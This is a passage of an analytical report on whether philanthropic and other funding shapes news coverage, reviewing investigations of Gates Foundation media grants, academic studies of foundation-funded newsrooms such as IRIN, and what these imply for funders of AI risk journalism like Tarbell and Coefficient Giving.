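| Lynette Bye | Tarbell fellowship | Probably before November 2025 | No editorial control | Current or recent fellow |
| Transformer | Coefficient Giving, through Tarbell | September 2025 | Funders do not select, review or influence stories | Main source of income |
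| People familiar with hosting at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media | Tarbell, which pays the fellows | December 2025 | Newsroom editors direct the fellows | Host newsrooms |
| Guardian spokesperson | Omidyar Network, funded series | April 2026 | Full editorial independence | Series still funded |
| Hank Green | ControlAI sponsorship | Spring 2026 | Offers a variety of views; says nothing on review | Paid for one episode |
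| Kevin Roose | Tarbell grant of $480,000 | October 2026 | No interference at Platformer | New grant |

Grantees under pressure from a funder have reasons to deny it, since admitting it could lose them the next grant and would tell readers and future employers that they gave in. This makes a denial weaker evidence of freedom, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a funder has interfered with a particular grantee, and that 95% of free grantees would say they were free, as would 70% of those who weren't. The grantee's denial should then lower the 20% only to about 16%.

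The same denial is stronger evidence when it comes from someone who no longer needs the funder. If only 30% of former grantees who had suffered interference would still deny it, a denial lowers the probability of interference from 20% to 7%. Some doubt remains because former grantees also have reputations to protect.

It is hard to find anyone in this field who has fully cut ties with it. Newton has dealt with Tarbell as a host, a grants judge and a grantee. If he had praised Tarbell before Machine Gods got its grant, he would have looked like a former beneficiary with little to gain. Tani also asked an outside expert, a leading thinker on ethics in nonprofit media, about the fellowship, but the person declined to comment because of links to one of the organisations involved.

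Kai Williams may be the best available witness among the journalists, because Understanding AI now pays his salary from subscriptions. He would know whether his work felt different once the Tarbell money stopped. But his editor, Timothy B. Lee, has served on Tarbell's grants panel, so criticizing Tarbell might still be awkward for Williams.

Even honest grantees can't say whether their opinions helped them get funded. Tarbell fellows, for example, don't see the applications that Tarbell rejected. A reader's comment under Messinger's list illustrates how a creator's opinions could attract funding. The reader suggested that somebody approach CGP Grey, a YouTuber with 6.8 million subscribers, about sponsorship. Grey had compared AI to biological weapons on a podcast, and the reader noted that he "seems to get the alignment concerns", meaning the fear that powerful AI will pursue goals its makers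 didn't intend.

Nothing indicates that a sponsor chose Grey for what he already thought. If one had, Grey could still have said honestly that the sponsor never told him what to think.

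## What happened when the Gates Foundation paid for journalism?

Funded journalists can seldom say what would have appeared without the money, so some outsiders have compared a funder's grants with the coverage that followed. They have studied the Gates Foundation most closely. Founded by Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates, it is one of the world's largest charities. It works mainly on global health, farming in poor countries and American schools, and has funded many of the newsrooms that cover those subjects.

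### Three investigations

Robert Fortner, a freelance journalist in Seattle, used to write about the Gates Foundation for Crosscut, a local news site. He stopped in November 2009, after Crosscut announced a $100,000 grant from the foundation. When he asked how the grant would affect coverage of the foundation, the editor, David Brewster, told him it would change nothing.

Fortner published a two-part series the following October. His article *How Ray Suarez Really Caught the Global Health Bug* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2010) opens with Ray Suarez, a correspondent on PBS NewsHour, the evening news programme on American public television. Suarez had said at a public talk that he covered global health because his executive producer asked whether he wanted to. Fortner added that Suarez had then written a proposal to the Gates Foundation, which gave the programme $3.6 million. The foundation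 also sponsored the talk and supplied the moderator. Suarez said that the programme kept "complete editorial independence" and did not seek approval for its projects.

In the second part, *The Web Grows Wider* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2010), Fortner turned to commercial news. ABC News was spending $4.5 million on a year of global health reporting, and the foundation was adding $1.5 million for overseas travel and production. The foundation was also sponsoring a new global development section at The Guardian, under an agreement that promised the paper editorial independence.

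In February 2011, the foundation's hometown paper, The Seattle Times, published Doughton and Heim's *Does Gates funding of media taint objectivity?*, which put the foundation's direct funding of media at nearly $50 million. That figure left out its largest media grant at the time. According to KNKX (2011), a local public radio station, the foundation had approved $19.9 million for the BBC the previous December and apparently never told the paper. Including that grant would have raised the total by about 40%.

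Tim Schwab, another freelance journalist, made the widest search. For *Journalism’s Gates keepers* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2020), he examined nearly 20,000 grants the foundation made through June 2020 and found that more than $250 million had gone to journalism. The recipients included the BBC, NBC, Al Jazeera, ProPublica, The Guardian and Le Monde.

Schwab's $250 million total is too low because the foundation publishes its grants but not its contracts, which pay for things like sponsored content. Schwab also counted recipients other than newsrooms, including training bodies, a film company, a New York Times charity appeal and an advertising agency that the foundation hired to build a "news site" about the successes of aid groups. The total is a fair measure of the foundation's interest in the media, but nobody knows how much of the money reached reporters.

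### Money for named subjects

The three investigations agree most clearly on earmarking. NPR had received $17.5 million in ten grants since 2000, or less than $1 million a year, and Schwab found that every grant was restricted to global health or education, both subjects the foundation works on. Education funding across many outlets was larger. McCambridge (2015), in *A Scary Mix of Journalism & Strategic Philanthropy*, put it at about $7 million a year over five years, shared among NPR, Education Week, Chalkbeat and others.

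These restricted grants supported the kind of coverage they were meant to fund. Suarez told Doughton and Heim that he could now cover stories he otherwise couldn't, such as river blindness in Tanzania. A $6 million programme paired experienced journalists with African newsrooms, and its supervisor said one collaboration helped reverse a ban on midwives in Malawi. Laurie Garrett, a Pulitzer-winning global health writer whose think tank had taken Gates money, would have preferred more varied voices. But she remembered being almost alone on the beat and was glad that other journalists would now be covering it too.

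Alexander Russo, an education writer, thought the foundation would not spend so much unless it helped its cause. He was still fairly relaxed about this, McCambridge reports, because he considered its agenda for schools moderate and its grants reasonably open. Others disputed that the agenda was moderate. Bill Gates was promoting the Common Core, a set of national school standards that many parents and politicians opposed, while his foundation paid reporters who covered it. Current's *Gates funding spurs doubts over pubmedia’s impartiality in education reporting* noted that few other funders were so prominent on an issue their grantees covered.

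Some earmarks specified more than a subject. The foundation gave NewsHour a list of possible stories, though Suarez said the foundation could not insist on any of them. Other grants named topics as narrow as clinical trials, which the foundation needed for the drugs and vaccines it was backing. Bunce (2016), in *Foundation Funding and International News*, found one call for proposals titled "Aid is working: Tell the world", which sought stories that would "debunk cynical views" about aid. That call set the conclusion before any reporting began, which goes further than any published grant term in AI risk media, including the Future of Life Institute's list of dangers.

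Bunce, a journalism scholar at City University London, focused more on how such grants affect the way reporters see their job. One scheme had funded more than 82 projects at an average of €18,000 each, or about €1.5 million in all. Applicants had to name a goal, which could be as specific as getting a law changed. She argued that funding on these terms puts journalists on the same side as the aid workers they cover, and that their stories are then judged by what changes afterwards.

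The Solutions Journalism Network, which trains reporters to write about responses to problems, received $6.3 million from the Gates Foundation, about a fifth of all the money it had ever raised. Schwab asked its co-founder David Bornstein for examples of critical reporting on Gates from the network. Bornstein objected to the question and said that stories about efforts to solve problems "tend to be not as critical as traditional journalism". A foundation that runs many projects and pays for stories about promising projects will get friendly coverage through its choice of genre, even if reporters are entirely free to write what they want.

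### Funded experts in funded outlets

In August 2019 NPR reported on an experiment that helped poor families move to better neighbourhoods. The researchers predicted that a child could earn $183,000 more over a lifetime. Every expert quoted had a connection to the Gates Foundation, which was helping to pay for the experiment. NPR disclosed in a note at the end that it also received Gates money. The reporter, Pam Fessler, told Schwab that the funding did not affect why or how NPR did the story, and that she had spoken to people she did not quote.

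Schwab found a similar pattern in an NPR report on global poverty that September. The report's two sources were the foundation and a think tank it funds.

It is hard to tell how much NPR's own grant contributed, because the foundation funds so many of the people a reporter might call. Bornstein described it as blanketing the world of global health and education with money. If 70% of the researchers in a field have Gates funding, a reporter who picks three at random will get three grantees about a third of the time, whether or not the reporter's outlet has Gates money. NPR could have reduced those odds by requiring at least one source without a financial tie to the foundation. Schwab suggests an editor might reasonably do this when the newsroom and the subject of the story have the same funder.

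The Gates Foundation also funded a daily email digest of global health news that the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health policy organisation, sent to journalists and officials. Fortner thought the digest included harsh criticism of other organisations but softened or omitted criticism of Gates. In one of his examples, from September 2010, the digest left out a Seattle Times story reporting that the Gates Foundation had acknowledged being too secretive and hard to work with. Two days later, the digest included a much warmer story from the same newspaper about the foundation's malaria research.

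A before-and-after pair from one newspaper in one week is better than most evidence in this dispute, though Fortner chose the pair himself from a digest that drew on more than 200 sources. Another of his examples is weaker than it looks. He noted that the digest never mentioned a critical Los Angeles Times series about the foundation's investments, but that series ran in January 2007, 21 months before the grant he describes. Kaiser may have received Gates money earlier. If not, the omission came before any Gates funding.

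### The missing criticism

Doughton and Heim wrote that few of the outlets funded by the Gates Foundation had produced any critical coverage of its programmes. Marc Cooper, a journalism professor they interviewed, found it "laughable" that outlets denied any influence, since every grant brings the hope of another. He gave no example of an editor acting on that incentive.

Schwab's most concrete example is Africa Check, a fact-checking organisation. In 2015 the foundation gave $383,000 to the Poynter Institute, an American school for journalists, to improve the accuracy of claims about health and development, and Poynter passed money on to Africa Check. Africa Check says it received another $1.5 million from the foundation in 2017 and 2019. Schwab found 16 Africa Check pieces that examined claims related to Gates. Nearly all of them supported or defended Bill and Melinda Gates or their foundation.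 The one mild exception corrected a foundation employee who had tweeted that malaria kills a child every 60 seconds, when the figure was every 108.

Africa Check's director, Noko Makgato, replied that funders had no influence on which claims it checked or what it concluded, and that it disclosed the funding in every check involving a funder. Poynter's Kelly McBride said she was "absolutely confident" no bias had resulted, but conceded she had not reviewed the work. McBride had become NPR's public editor that year and later examined the network's deal for Machine Gods.

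During the pandemic, PolitiFact and USA Today published fact-checks defending Gates against false claims. Poynter, which runs PolitiFact, and Gannett, which owns USA Today, had both taken Gates money. According to Schwab, the fact-checks counted among the falsehoods the idea that the foundation had investments in companies developing covid vaccines and treatments. The foundation's own website and tax forms showed that it did. Fact-checkers also make mistakes about people who don't fund them, and the claims about Gates in 2020 were mostly absurd, so a true one could easily be mistaken for another falsehood. Still, anybody can check this error, and it favoured the funder.

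Funded outlets sometimes criticised the foundation. Within weeks of announcing its deal, The Guardian ran a blog post attacking the foundation's investments in genetically modified crops. Bunce points out that the paper later campaigned for the foundation to sell its fossil fuel holdings. NPR covered the foundation's decision to give an award to India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, despite his human rights record, but so did most large outlets. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit that received Gates money for its global health reporting, published "How Covax failed on its promise to vaccinate the world", an investigation into a vaccine scheme the foundation had helped set up. The Disinformation Chronicle, a partisan newsletter, cites this investigation in *Stat Called Out for Conflicts of Interest Once Again* to argue that such an outlet must be compromised.

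Fortner compared two Guardian articles. The first, published earlier in 2010 than the partnership announcement, discussed whether the foundation was the future of giving and whether that was a good thing. The second, published three days after the announcement, was a profile of Melinda Gates that he thought came close to worship. But he compared only these two articles, which had different writers, and the writer of the profile did put the critics' case to her.

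Some funded journalists stayed away from the foundation and its projects. Sarah Boseley, The Guardian's health editor, said she avoided covering it because the coverage would be "too good" and she did not want to appear to be doing it favours. She had held back from a story for this reason once or twice. Suarez made an effort to avoid projects that his funder also paid for. Dan Green, who ran the foundation's media grants, wrote in an essay for the American Press Institute that an editor at one grantee had phoned to say his organisation could no longer do polio stories because Gates had become so outspoken about polio. The two sides agreed that the arrangement was helping neither of them.

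Bunce based her case study partly on Boseley's remarks and concluded that grantees worry about looking compromised to their audience. The resulting self-censorship is odd because it removes praise along with criticism. Fortner pointed out that a reporter who leaves the foundation out of a malaria story to avoid looking compromised also leaves out the organisation that paid for the vaccine trial, so viewers never learn how much of global health depends on one donor.

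Bunce wrote that concerns about foundation funding reducing criticism "have not been evidenced at this stage", because nobody had systematically studied how foundation money affected international news.

### Calls to the editors

Fortner and a colleague, Alex Park, later wrote two critical investigations of the foundation, one for the Dutch site De Correspondent and one for HuffPost. The foundation bypassed them and contacted their editors about both stories. Rachel Lonsdale, who led its polio communications, told the editor at De Correspondent that the foundation typically liked to speak to the editors of freelancers it dealt with, partly to form "a longer term relationship". De Correspondent declined the call because it thought this might compromise its independence. Editors at both outlets told Schwab that the foundation's contact with them raised questions about whether it was trying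 to influence the stories.

The foundation replied that Lonsdale was doing ordinary media relations, which is plausible because press officers often call editors. They usually call to complain, though, and Lonsdale offered help. Park thought the foundation wanted a channel it could use later.

Either way, the episode is weak evidence about the effect of grants. Schwab doesn't report that De Correspondent or HuffPost had any Gates money, and both published. OpenAI put harsher pressure on NBC over the Tarbell fellow's story in 2025 without funding NBC's newsroom. A large organisation can pressure editors whether or not it funds them, and a grant would matter here only if it made an editor more likely to take the funder's call.

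### After 2020

Schwab's study first led to belated disclosures. Bornstein and his co-founder, Tina Rosenberg, wrote a New York Times column called Fixes, which had praised Gates-funded projects without mentioning that the foundation funded their network. Schwab found 15 columns that mentioned the Gateses, their foundation or its grantees. The writers agreed that several needed a disclosure and asked the paper to add it, but argued that others did not. For example, one column profiled a chain of schools that Bill Gates had backed personally, while their network's money came from the foundation.

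The Times did nothing for months. It acted in March 2021, after BuzzFeed News exposed a separate conflict involving another columnist, and told Schwab that it had amended four columns and was working on two more. Schwab reported in Columbia Journalism Review's *The conflict over conflicts of interest* (2021) that the paper would not explain how it had settled on six.

Schwab expanded his case in a 2023 book, *The Bill Gates Problem*. According to *The Bill Gates and Big Philanthropy Problems—and Ours*, from the conservative think tank Capital Research Center, he argues that the foundation shapes what people know about its work by paying both news outlets and the experts they quote, often in ways the public can't see. The Center also reports his claim that people who take the foundation's grants sign agreements not to discuss it. The Guardian's campaign against the foundation's investments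 makes it hard to believe that newsrooms signed such agreements.

Critics have faulted the book's tone and sourcing. One reviewer quoted by Book Marks, a site that collects reviews, thought Schwab made a strong case about the foundation's work but objected to his "casual smears of other journalists". A mostly sympathetic reviewer at International Health Policies, a newsletter, saw it as a weakness that almost nobody would give an interview. Most of the anonymous sources said speaking openly would be career suicide. This is evidence of fear among the foundation's grantees, but the sources seem to have been largely people in global health, who have fewer alternatives than journalists.

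Schwab thinks the reception of his book, *The Bill Gates Problem*, proved his point. In *The one-year anniversary of "The Bill Gates Problem"*, he wrote that no news outlet in Seattle had covered the book, and neither had NPR, whose Gates funding he now put at $25 million. He also wrote that a prominent American outlet had prepared an interview with him but never ran it. By his account, the outlet told him it was afraid Gates would sue, and he then found that one of its top editors sat on the board of a charity with a great deal of Gates money. He doesn't name the outlet, so readers can't check the story. Most books get no coverage on NPR, and the New York Times, which he accused of hostility, reviewed his book and then recommended it.

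He also reports some change among journalists. A Dutch reporter announced that he would no longer apply for grants so closely tied to a lobby. A Forbes writer covering demands that the foundation pay reparations disclosed that she had once received its money through intermediaries.

### Did the grants cause the friendly coverage?

One question at a December 2023 webinar for health reporters was whether journalists go easy on Gates because they have absorbed the idea of the good billionaire or because his grants influence them. Schwab said it may be both, according to AHCJ's *Reckoning with the Bill Gates mythos* (2023).

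His own evidence can't separate the two. He acknowledged in 2020 that outlets with no obvious financial tie to Gates also tended to report on the foundation favourably. He suggested that decades of giving had shaped the wider story about Gates and that the press is always looking for heroes. A 2015 Vox article on how uncritically journalists covered the foundation did not name grants to newsrooms as a cause.

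The Africa Check tally has the same problem, because Schwab had no count of what fact-checkers without Gates money concluded about similar claims. So many of the rumours about Gates are false that a fact-checker without his money might side with him 90% of the time. In that case, there would be a 51% chance that no more than one of 16 checks went against him, and Africa Check's record would be unremarkable. If the rate were 70%, the chance would be less than 3%. Nobody has collected the actual rate, although it could be counted from other fact-checkers' published work.

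A proper test would compare outlets that began receiving Gates money in a known year with similar outlets that never did, scoring their coverage of the foundation before and after that year. If the share of critical coverage fell from 20% to 10% at the funded outlets and from 20% to 12% at the others, the grants would account for about two points of the ten-point fall. Even that might overstate their effect, since an editor who already admires the foundation is more likely to apply for its money. The test would also miss any influence the foundation has on all the outlets by funding the experts they quote.

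I find the case for earmarking convincing because the grant descriptions prove it. I find the evidence of avoidance believable because journalists reported it against their own interest. The claim that newsroom grants led to favourable coverage is plausible but unproven. Nearly everyone covered the foundation favourably, whether or not it paid them, and this is what most needs explaining.

### What carries over to AI risk media

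The Gates Foundation paid for coverage of global health, a field in which it was one of the largest actors, and a reporter could hardly write about that field for a month without running into it. AI reporters can go much longer without mentioning Coefficient Giving or the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Boseley's difficulty should therefore be rarer among them, and counting friendly articles about the funder, as Schwab did, would find very few.

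The closer equivalent is Anthropic, which AI reporters cover constantly. If a funded reporter backed away from it, as Boseley backed away from Gates, the gap in their coverage would be obvious. That makes favouritism towards Anthropic easier to detect than favouritism towards Gates was. The funders' interest is also less direct, because Tarbell's donors hold or held shares in a company that other people run, whereas Gates's foundation itself ran the programmes that journalists were supposed to scrutinise.

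AI coverage has much the same problem with funded experts. Coefficient Giving pays for most of Tarbell as well as for research and policy work on AI risk, so a Tarbell fellow could easily write the AI version of NPR's housing story, with the same donor funding the reporter and everyone quoted. A note about the reporter's salary would not tell readers who pays the experts. AI reporters can find many people with other sources of income to quote, but most of them work at AI companies, which have their own stake.

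Disclosure was weakest in the Gates case when the money came through an intermediary. The Pulitzer Center used Gates money to help pay for 59 stories and declined to tell Fortner which ones. The Times took years to mention that Gates indirectly funded some of its columnists. Tarbell is also an intermediary, between Coefficient Giving and about 20 newsrooms, and it leaves disclosure to the newsrooms.

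The Gates Foundation wanted hopeful stories about aid. Newsrooms usually report failures, so a run of hopeful stories on one network stands out. Funders worried about AI want stories about danger and corporate misconduct, which newsrooms like anyway. A tilt towards alarm in AI coverage would therefore be harder to notice and harder to attribute to the grants.

How much a grant matters also depends on the recipient's other funding. NPR's Gates grants did not average much more than $1 million a year, and the network had federal support until Congress ended it in 2025. In April 2026 NPR announced gifts of $113 million, including $80 million from Connie Ballmer, whose husband used to run Microsoft, according to New England Public Media's *NPR receives $113 million in charitable gifts* (2026). Her gift is more than three times what Schwab says Gates gave NPR in over two decades.

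Ballmer's money is for technology rather than any particular beat, a looser restriction than Gates imposed or Tarbell attached to its grant for NPR's Power and Influence team. But her family's fortune comes from one of the biggest companies in AI. An anonymous donor gave another $33 million, so nobody outside NPR can compare its coverage with that donor's interests.

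## What have studies of foundation-funded newsrooms found?

Schwab and the other reporters who investigated the Gates Foundation chose their own examples. Academics have tried to be more systematic, mostly by interviewing journalists and grantmakers. In *Examining the Journalism Philanthropy Model*, Lincoln (2025) reviewed this literature with a focus on the United States, calling the findings on journalists' independence "somewhat conflicting" and noting a "dearth" of research on how funding affects the news itself. Researchers therefore know a fair amount about how grants change newsroom work but very little about how they change coverage.

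### Interviews with journalists and funders

Ferrucci and Nelson (2019), in *The New Advertisers*, drew on interviews conducted between 2015 and 2018 with 37 journalists at 30 American nonprofit newsrooms and seven employees of five foundations. All but one of the journalists described grants that came with an expectation to use some new technology, such as virtual reality. One said that to keep the money coming, "I would have to reinvent this place every year or so."

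Most of the journalists, and all the foundation employees, also said that foundations wanted newsrooms to involve their audiences more, for example in choosing stories. One reporter felt that editors made staff use a grant-funded audience platform more than necessary to justify having it. Grants brought extra duties too, such as giving conference talks about how a newsroom had spent the money.

In their own summary for the Columbia Journalism Review, Ferrucci and Nelson wrote that the funding did not push journalists towards or away from particular topics. That is the most reassuring result in the literature, but it may not apply to AI. They interviewed people at foundations such as the Knight Foundation, which fund journalism for its own sake and want to find out how news organisations can survive. Such funders naturally care more about how reporters work than about what they cover. Coefficient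 Giving and the Future of Life Institute care about AI, so any influence they have is more likely to affect which subjects reporters cover.

Ferrucci and Nelson also concluded that foundations have "arguably more control over news production processes than advertising ever did". Their interviews can't establish that, because they recorded perceptions of foundations and did not measure what advertisers had done. A smaller but more telling finding is that foundation employees worried that grantees reported failures less readily than successes, for fear of losing further money. This is the renewal incentive as described by funders' own staff, although it concerns what grantees tell funders rather than what they publish.

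For another study, published in 2019, Scott, Bunce and Wright interviewed foundations that fund international nonprofit news and the journalists they pay. According to Lincoln, they found that journalists took on work such as fundraising and marketing, judged themselves more by what their stories achieved, and organised more of their coverage around themes. According to CJR's *For Nonprofit Newsrooms, Ethical Funding Is Essential*, Scott and colleagues thought the money encouraged long pieces outside the day's news, on topics that broadly matched the priorities of the most active foundations.

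Those findings are more relevant to AI risk media. Tarbell funds reporting on a particular theme and judges pitches partly on their impact, so its grantees face both incentives that Scott and colleagues describe. These incentives affect which stories a reporter thinks are worth doing, but they don't determine what the stories conclude.

Other researchers have also linked newsrooms' choices to what funders want. Konieczna and Powers found that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists chose stories partly by whether they would get a reaction. They attributed this emphasis on impact partly to the consortium's funders, though investigative reporters generally want a reaction whoever funds them. Nelson and Dahmen (2023), who studied a project of the Solutions Journalism Network, argued that publishers try editorial experiments "because it is what journalists know that funders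 want". Jessica Huseman, the editorial director of Votebeat, a nonprofit that covers voting, told CJR that many nonprofit newsrooms take on projects they would otherwise never do, until they lose sight of why they exist.

In *Funding the News*, Nisbet and colleagues (2018) analysed 32,422 journalism and media grants, worth $1.8 billion, that 6,568 foundations made between 2010 and 2015. Money for news production went heavily to a few dozen successful nonprofits and to coverage of a handful of issues. Public media received 44% of the total, and 25 stations and producers received 70% of that share. The records show what foundations paid for, but not what the outlets would have covered without the grants. Although two foundations paid for the research, Nisbet and colleagues criticised how foundations distribute their money.

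Several studies give a more favourable picture of editorial independence. Myers (2018) studied foreign aid money in Nigerian newspapers and found that journalists had considerable freedom and could push back against funders. Van 't Hof and Deuze (2023) interviewed foundation staff in the Netherlands, who knew how much power they had and said they tried not to use it on their grantees' journalism. Ha (2024) interviewed American journalism funders and found that most foundations, intermediaries and grantees "acknowledge and honor editorial independence". But Ha also found that organisations defined independence differently, so a funder that sends its grantees story ideas and one that doesn't could both claim to honour it.

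Van 't Hof and Deuze, and Ha, relied mainly on funders, who have as much reason as grantees to deny interference. Schiffrin (2017) studied newsrooms in poorer countries and reported cases in which foundations seemed to encourage grantees to cover certain stories, avoid others or report them in a particular way. These studies don't necessarily contradict each other, since most funders may well leave their grantees alone while a few do not. Interviews with a few dozen people can't show how many funders interfere.

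### How often do funders see or change stories?

A 2016 American Press Institute study of nonprofit news found that funders rarely review journalism before publication, according to Ferrucci and Nelson. *Foundation-funded Journalism, Philanthrocapitalism and Tainted Donors* (Wright, Scott and Bunce, 2019) reports that the study also found that few outlets had written ethical guidelines and few had ever left a funder or returned a grant.

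Preston, Rosenstiel and colleagues ran a larger survey in 2023 at NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. It covered 129 foundations, 293 nonprofit news organisations and 138 commercial newsrooms that had accepted grants. CJR reports the answers of 138 outlets to questions about interference:

| What the outlet reported | How often | Outlets (of 138) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed content because of a donor | Hardly ever | 4 |
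| | Only sometimes | 1 |
| | About half the time | 1 |
| Let funders see editorial content before publication | Very rarely | 5 |
| | Usually or always | 4 |

About 4% of the outlets admitted to changing content for a donor, and about 7% to showing funders work in advance. CJR attributes these admissions to nonprofits, but 138 is the number of commercial newsrooms in the survey, so they probably came from those newsrooms. Outlets have reason to underreport both practices. If only half of the outlets that changed content for a donor admitted it, the true share would be about 9%.

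Funders choose subjects much more often than newsrooms report changing content for them. Nearly a third of the foundations had paid for journalism meant to investigate a specific topic.

The survey also found that 68% of the nonprofits had a written policy on disclosing funders, while 72% of the commercial newsrooms had none. Tarbell leaves disclosure to its host newsrooms, many of which are commercial, such as Bloomberg and The Verge, and so are less likely to have such a policy.

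WNET, New York's public television station, is one of the few newsrooms known to have returned a large grant. In 2013 PBS NewsHour Weekend, which WNET produced, began *Pension Peril*, a two-year series about the cost of public employees' retirement benefits. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation funded it with a $3.5 million grant. John Arnold, a billionaire hedge fund manager, had long been involved in efforts to change pension policy. The programme did not tell viewers about the grant, which was revealed by David Sirota, a journalist at the website PandoDaily.

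WNET's head of programming, Stephen Segaller, called this "a mistake, pure and simple". He said WNET had sought the money because it thought pensions were an important subject, and that the foundation never tried to direct the reporting. WNET returned the gift less than three months after the series began, to remove any perception that the foundation's interests had affected it.

Nobody showed that Arnold's foundation had changed a story. A programme fails PBS's "perception test" if a significant number of reasonable viewers would conclude that a funder had influenced it, whether or not they are right. A series on AI laws paid for by the Future of Life Institute would probably fail the same test. A Tarbell fellowship is harder to judge. Coefficient Giving, which funds Tarbell, also pays for AI policy work, but Tarbell and the newsroom's editors both stand between it and the story.

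### A newsroom that changed donors

The closest thing to an experiment is the change of funder at IRIN, an online news agency that covers humanitarian crises. The United Nations stopped funding it at the end of 2014, after a series of disputes over editorial freedom. On 1 January 2015 the Jynwel Foundation, run by the Malaysian billionaire Jho Low, became its main donor with a pledge of $25 million.

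Scott, Bunce and Wright studied the newsroom during the change for *Donor Power and the News* (2017). They coded every original English-language item that IRIN published from November 2014 to November 2015, interviewed all its contracted staff, observed 47 editorial meetings and read the staff's online discussions.

Research on IRIN, a newsroom funded by the Jynwel foundation, found no direct influence on its content. Jynwel's representatives had no contact with IRIN's journalists, suggested no stories and saw none before publication. But Jynwel wanted IRIN to be more visible and required it to aim to earn a third of its budget from sources other than grants within five years. Managers told each journalist to produce something every day. IRIN's monthly output rose from 38 items in December to 73 in March, while the average length fell from 1,329 words in December to 888 in January.

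Jynwel was one cause, but IRIN's staff also wanted a bigger audience, because earning their own money would make them less dependent on a single donor. They pursued this harder than Low had asked, as he had said they shouldn't need to worry about money at first. An outlet can therefore change its journalism to depend less on a donor, as well as to please one.

The monthly figures show how easily a comparison of coverage before and after a grant can mislead:

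| Share of items | Nov 2014 | Dec 2014 | Jan 2015 | Feb 2015 | Mar 2015 | Apr 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoting local citizens | 59% | 37% | 36% | 34% | 42% | 61% |
| Told as a human-interest story | 13% | 6% | 7% | 10% | 17% | 33% |

The share of IRIN items that quoted local people nearly halved between November and February, but this can't simply be attributed to Jynwel's money. Most of the fall came in December, while the UN was still paying, and by April the share was back above its November level. Scott and colleagues link the dip partly to uncertain budgets, which had disrupted IRIN's network of freelance reporters. Staff therefore wrote more of the items, and they quoted local people less often than freelancers did.

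IRIN also became slightly more critical. Exposés, investigations and campaigning pieces rose from 4% of items in the last two months of UN funding to 6.5% afterwards, and most of the journalists thought their coverage had become more critical. At December's rate of output, though, 4% is only one or two items a month. The comparison is also between two donors, one of which had quarrelled with IRIN over its journalism, so it doesn't show what, if anything, IRIN would have published without a donor.

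Low was a particularly awkward donor because reports that he had helped to misappropriate money from 1MDB, a Malaysian state development company, multiplied during 2015. The US Justice Department later alleged that he had helped to embezzle billions of dollars, and Low denied wrongdoing. Wright and colleagues used 32 interviews to study how the newsroom coped. IRIN never published a favourable story about Low or his foundation. But it would not normally have covered the scandal either, because economic development was outside its usual subject, so its silence about him is weak evidence of either independence or fear.

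IRIN's managers did face some pressure. At a branding workshop in July 2015, Low's PR consultant, who had never thought of IRIN as a watchdog, asked whether it really saw itself that way. Managers believed Low's representatives wanted a shinier, more upbeat approach to international aid, but Wright and colleagues found no softening in IRIN's coverage of the aid industry after the workshop.

IRIN's journalists left dealings with the donor to their managers, which protected their reporting from the donor's influence but also discouraged them from discussing where the money came from. In about 295,000 words of online newsroom conversation, including long debates about humanitarian ethics, they never mentioned the allegations against Low. At least two editors were worried but kept it to themselves. The same thing could happen at a newsroom that hosts a Tarbell fellow. A reporter who never deals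 with Coefficient Giving is well protected from its views, but also has little reason to ask about its founders' stake in Anthropic.

The arrangement ended because other organisations feared for their reputations. The Overseas Development Institute, a London think tank that handled IRIN's money, refused to accept any more from Jynwel, and prospective board members were uneasy. IRIN had received $2 million of the promised $25 million, and several journalists lost their contracts. Low's unreliability seems to have harmed IRIN more than his opinions did. Managers had prepared for him to interfere, but he rarely answered them and once paid so late that the journalists went several weeks without pay.

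### Advertisers, governments and Google

Advertisers, like foundations, have an interest in the news they fund. Ferrucci and Nelson point out that newspapers kept a wall between advertising and editorial staff for decades, but researchers still found signs of advertisers' influence. According to a 2022 study by Konieczna, cited by Lincoln, advertisers mainly want to reach customers, while foundations pay for journalism because of its effect on society. On that view, a foundation has more reason than most advertisers to care what an article says, though an advertiser will care a great deal about an article on its own business.

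In a study published in July 2026, Chris Arsenault, a journalism professor at Western University in Ontario, surveyed reporters whose jobs depend on Canada's Local Journalism Initiative, which has provided more than C$128 million in government grants since 2019. According to Renton Reporter's *Canadian research finds that, no, government support doesn’t skew news* (2026), none of them could name a story that the grant had stopped them from pursuing or made them reframe. But several said advertisers had put pressure on reporters at some smaller papers.

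Asking the same reporters about both advertisers and the government is a good design, because a reporter who is generally reluctant to admit pressure should be reluctant about both. But it is easier to complain about an advertiser, which blames somebody else, than to admit going easy on the government, which casts doubt on the reporter's own work and on the programme that pays their salary.

Arsenault's respondents worked almost entirely for small-town papers and presumably wrote more about local councils than about the national government, which would make conflicts rarer. The Renton Reporter column is by Brier Dudley of The Seattle Times, who campaigns for support for the local press and welcomed the result.

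About two-thirds of the reporters worried that the grants could look like a conflict of interest, as The Guardian's health editor did about Gates money. Arsenault also criticised the programme's output quotas, which he thought could encourage quick, shallow stories at the expense of investigations. IRIN's daily target similarly affected the length of its items. In both cases, a rule about quantity changed what readers got without favouring any viewpoint.

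Grants can also free journalists from pressure to attract large audiences. Nee (2011), whom Scott and colleagues cite, interviewed leaders of nonprofit newsrooms, who said that donors' money let them choose stories for their merit and public impact rather than their popularity. In AI coverage, a salaried fellow has less need than a YouTuber to attract views with a frightening title. The public may agree, since Ha found that American adults trust foundation-funded journalism considerably more than advertising-funded news.

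Benson (2018) doubted that replacing advertisers with foundations changes as much as people hope. He compared the boards of commercial news companies, nonprofit newsrooms and major journalism funders, and found that financial elites dominated all three, though slightly less at the nonprofits and foundations. He also thought that foundations make contradictory demands by wanting newsrooms both to give their work away to increase its impact and to support themselves financially.

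Technology companies also fund journalism. Hermida and Young (2024) studied Google's Innovation Challenge, a grant programme for newsrooms, and argued that it encouraged publishers to see innovation as a financial problem that readers should solve by paying. This suited Google, which governments were pressing to pay more for news. Google also makes some of the most powerful AI models, so a grant from it to an AI reporter would create a more direct conflict of interest than one from Coefficient Giving. Tarbell's ban on money from frontier AI companies rules out such grants for its fellows and grantees.

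### What these designs can detect

Interviews can reveal pressure that someone noticed and is willing to describe. They are good at finding demands that journalists resent and readily complain about, such as pointless technology and extra conferences. A reporter is less likely to mention a story they talked themselves out of, and may not remember it. Interviews with grantees also leave out the people whom funders turned down, so they provide almost no evidence of how funders' choice of grantees affects coverage.

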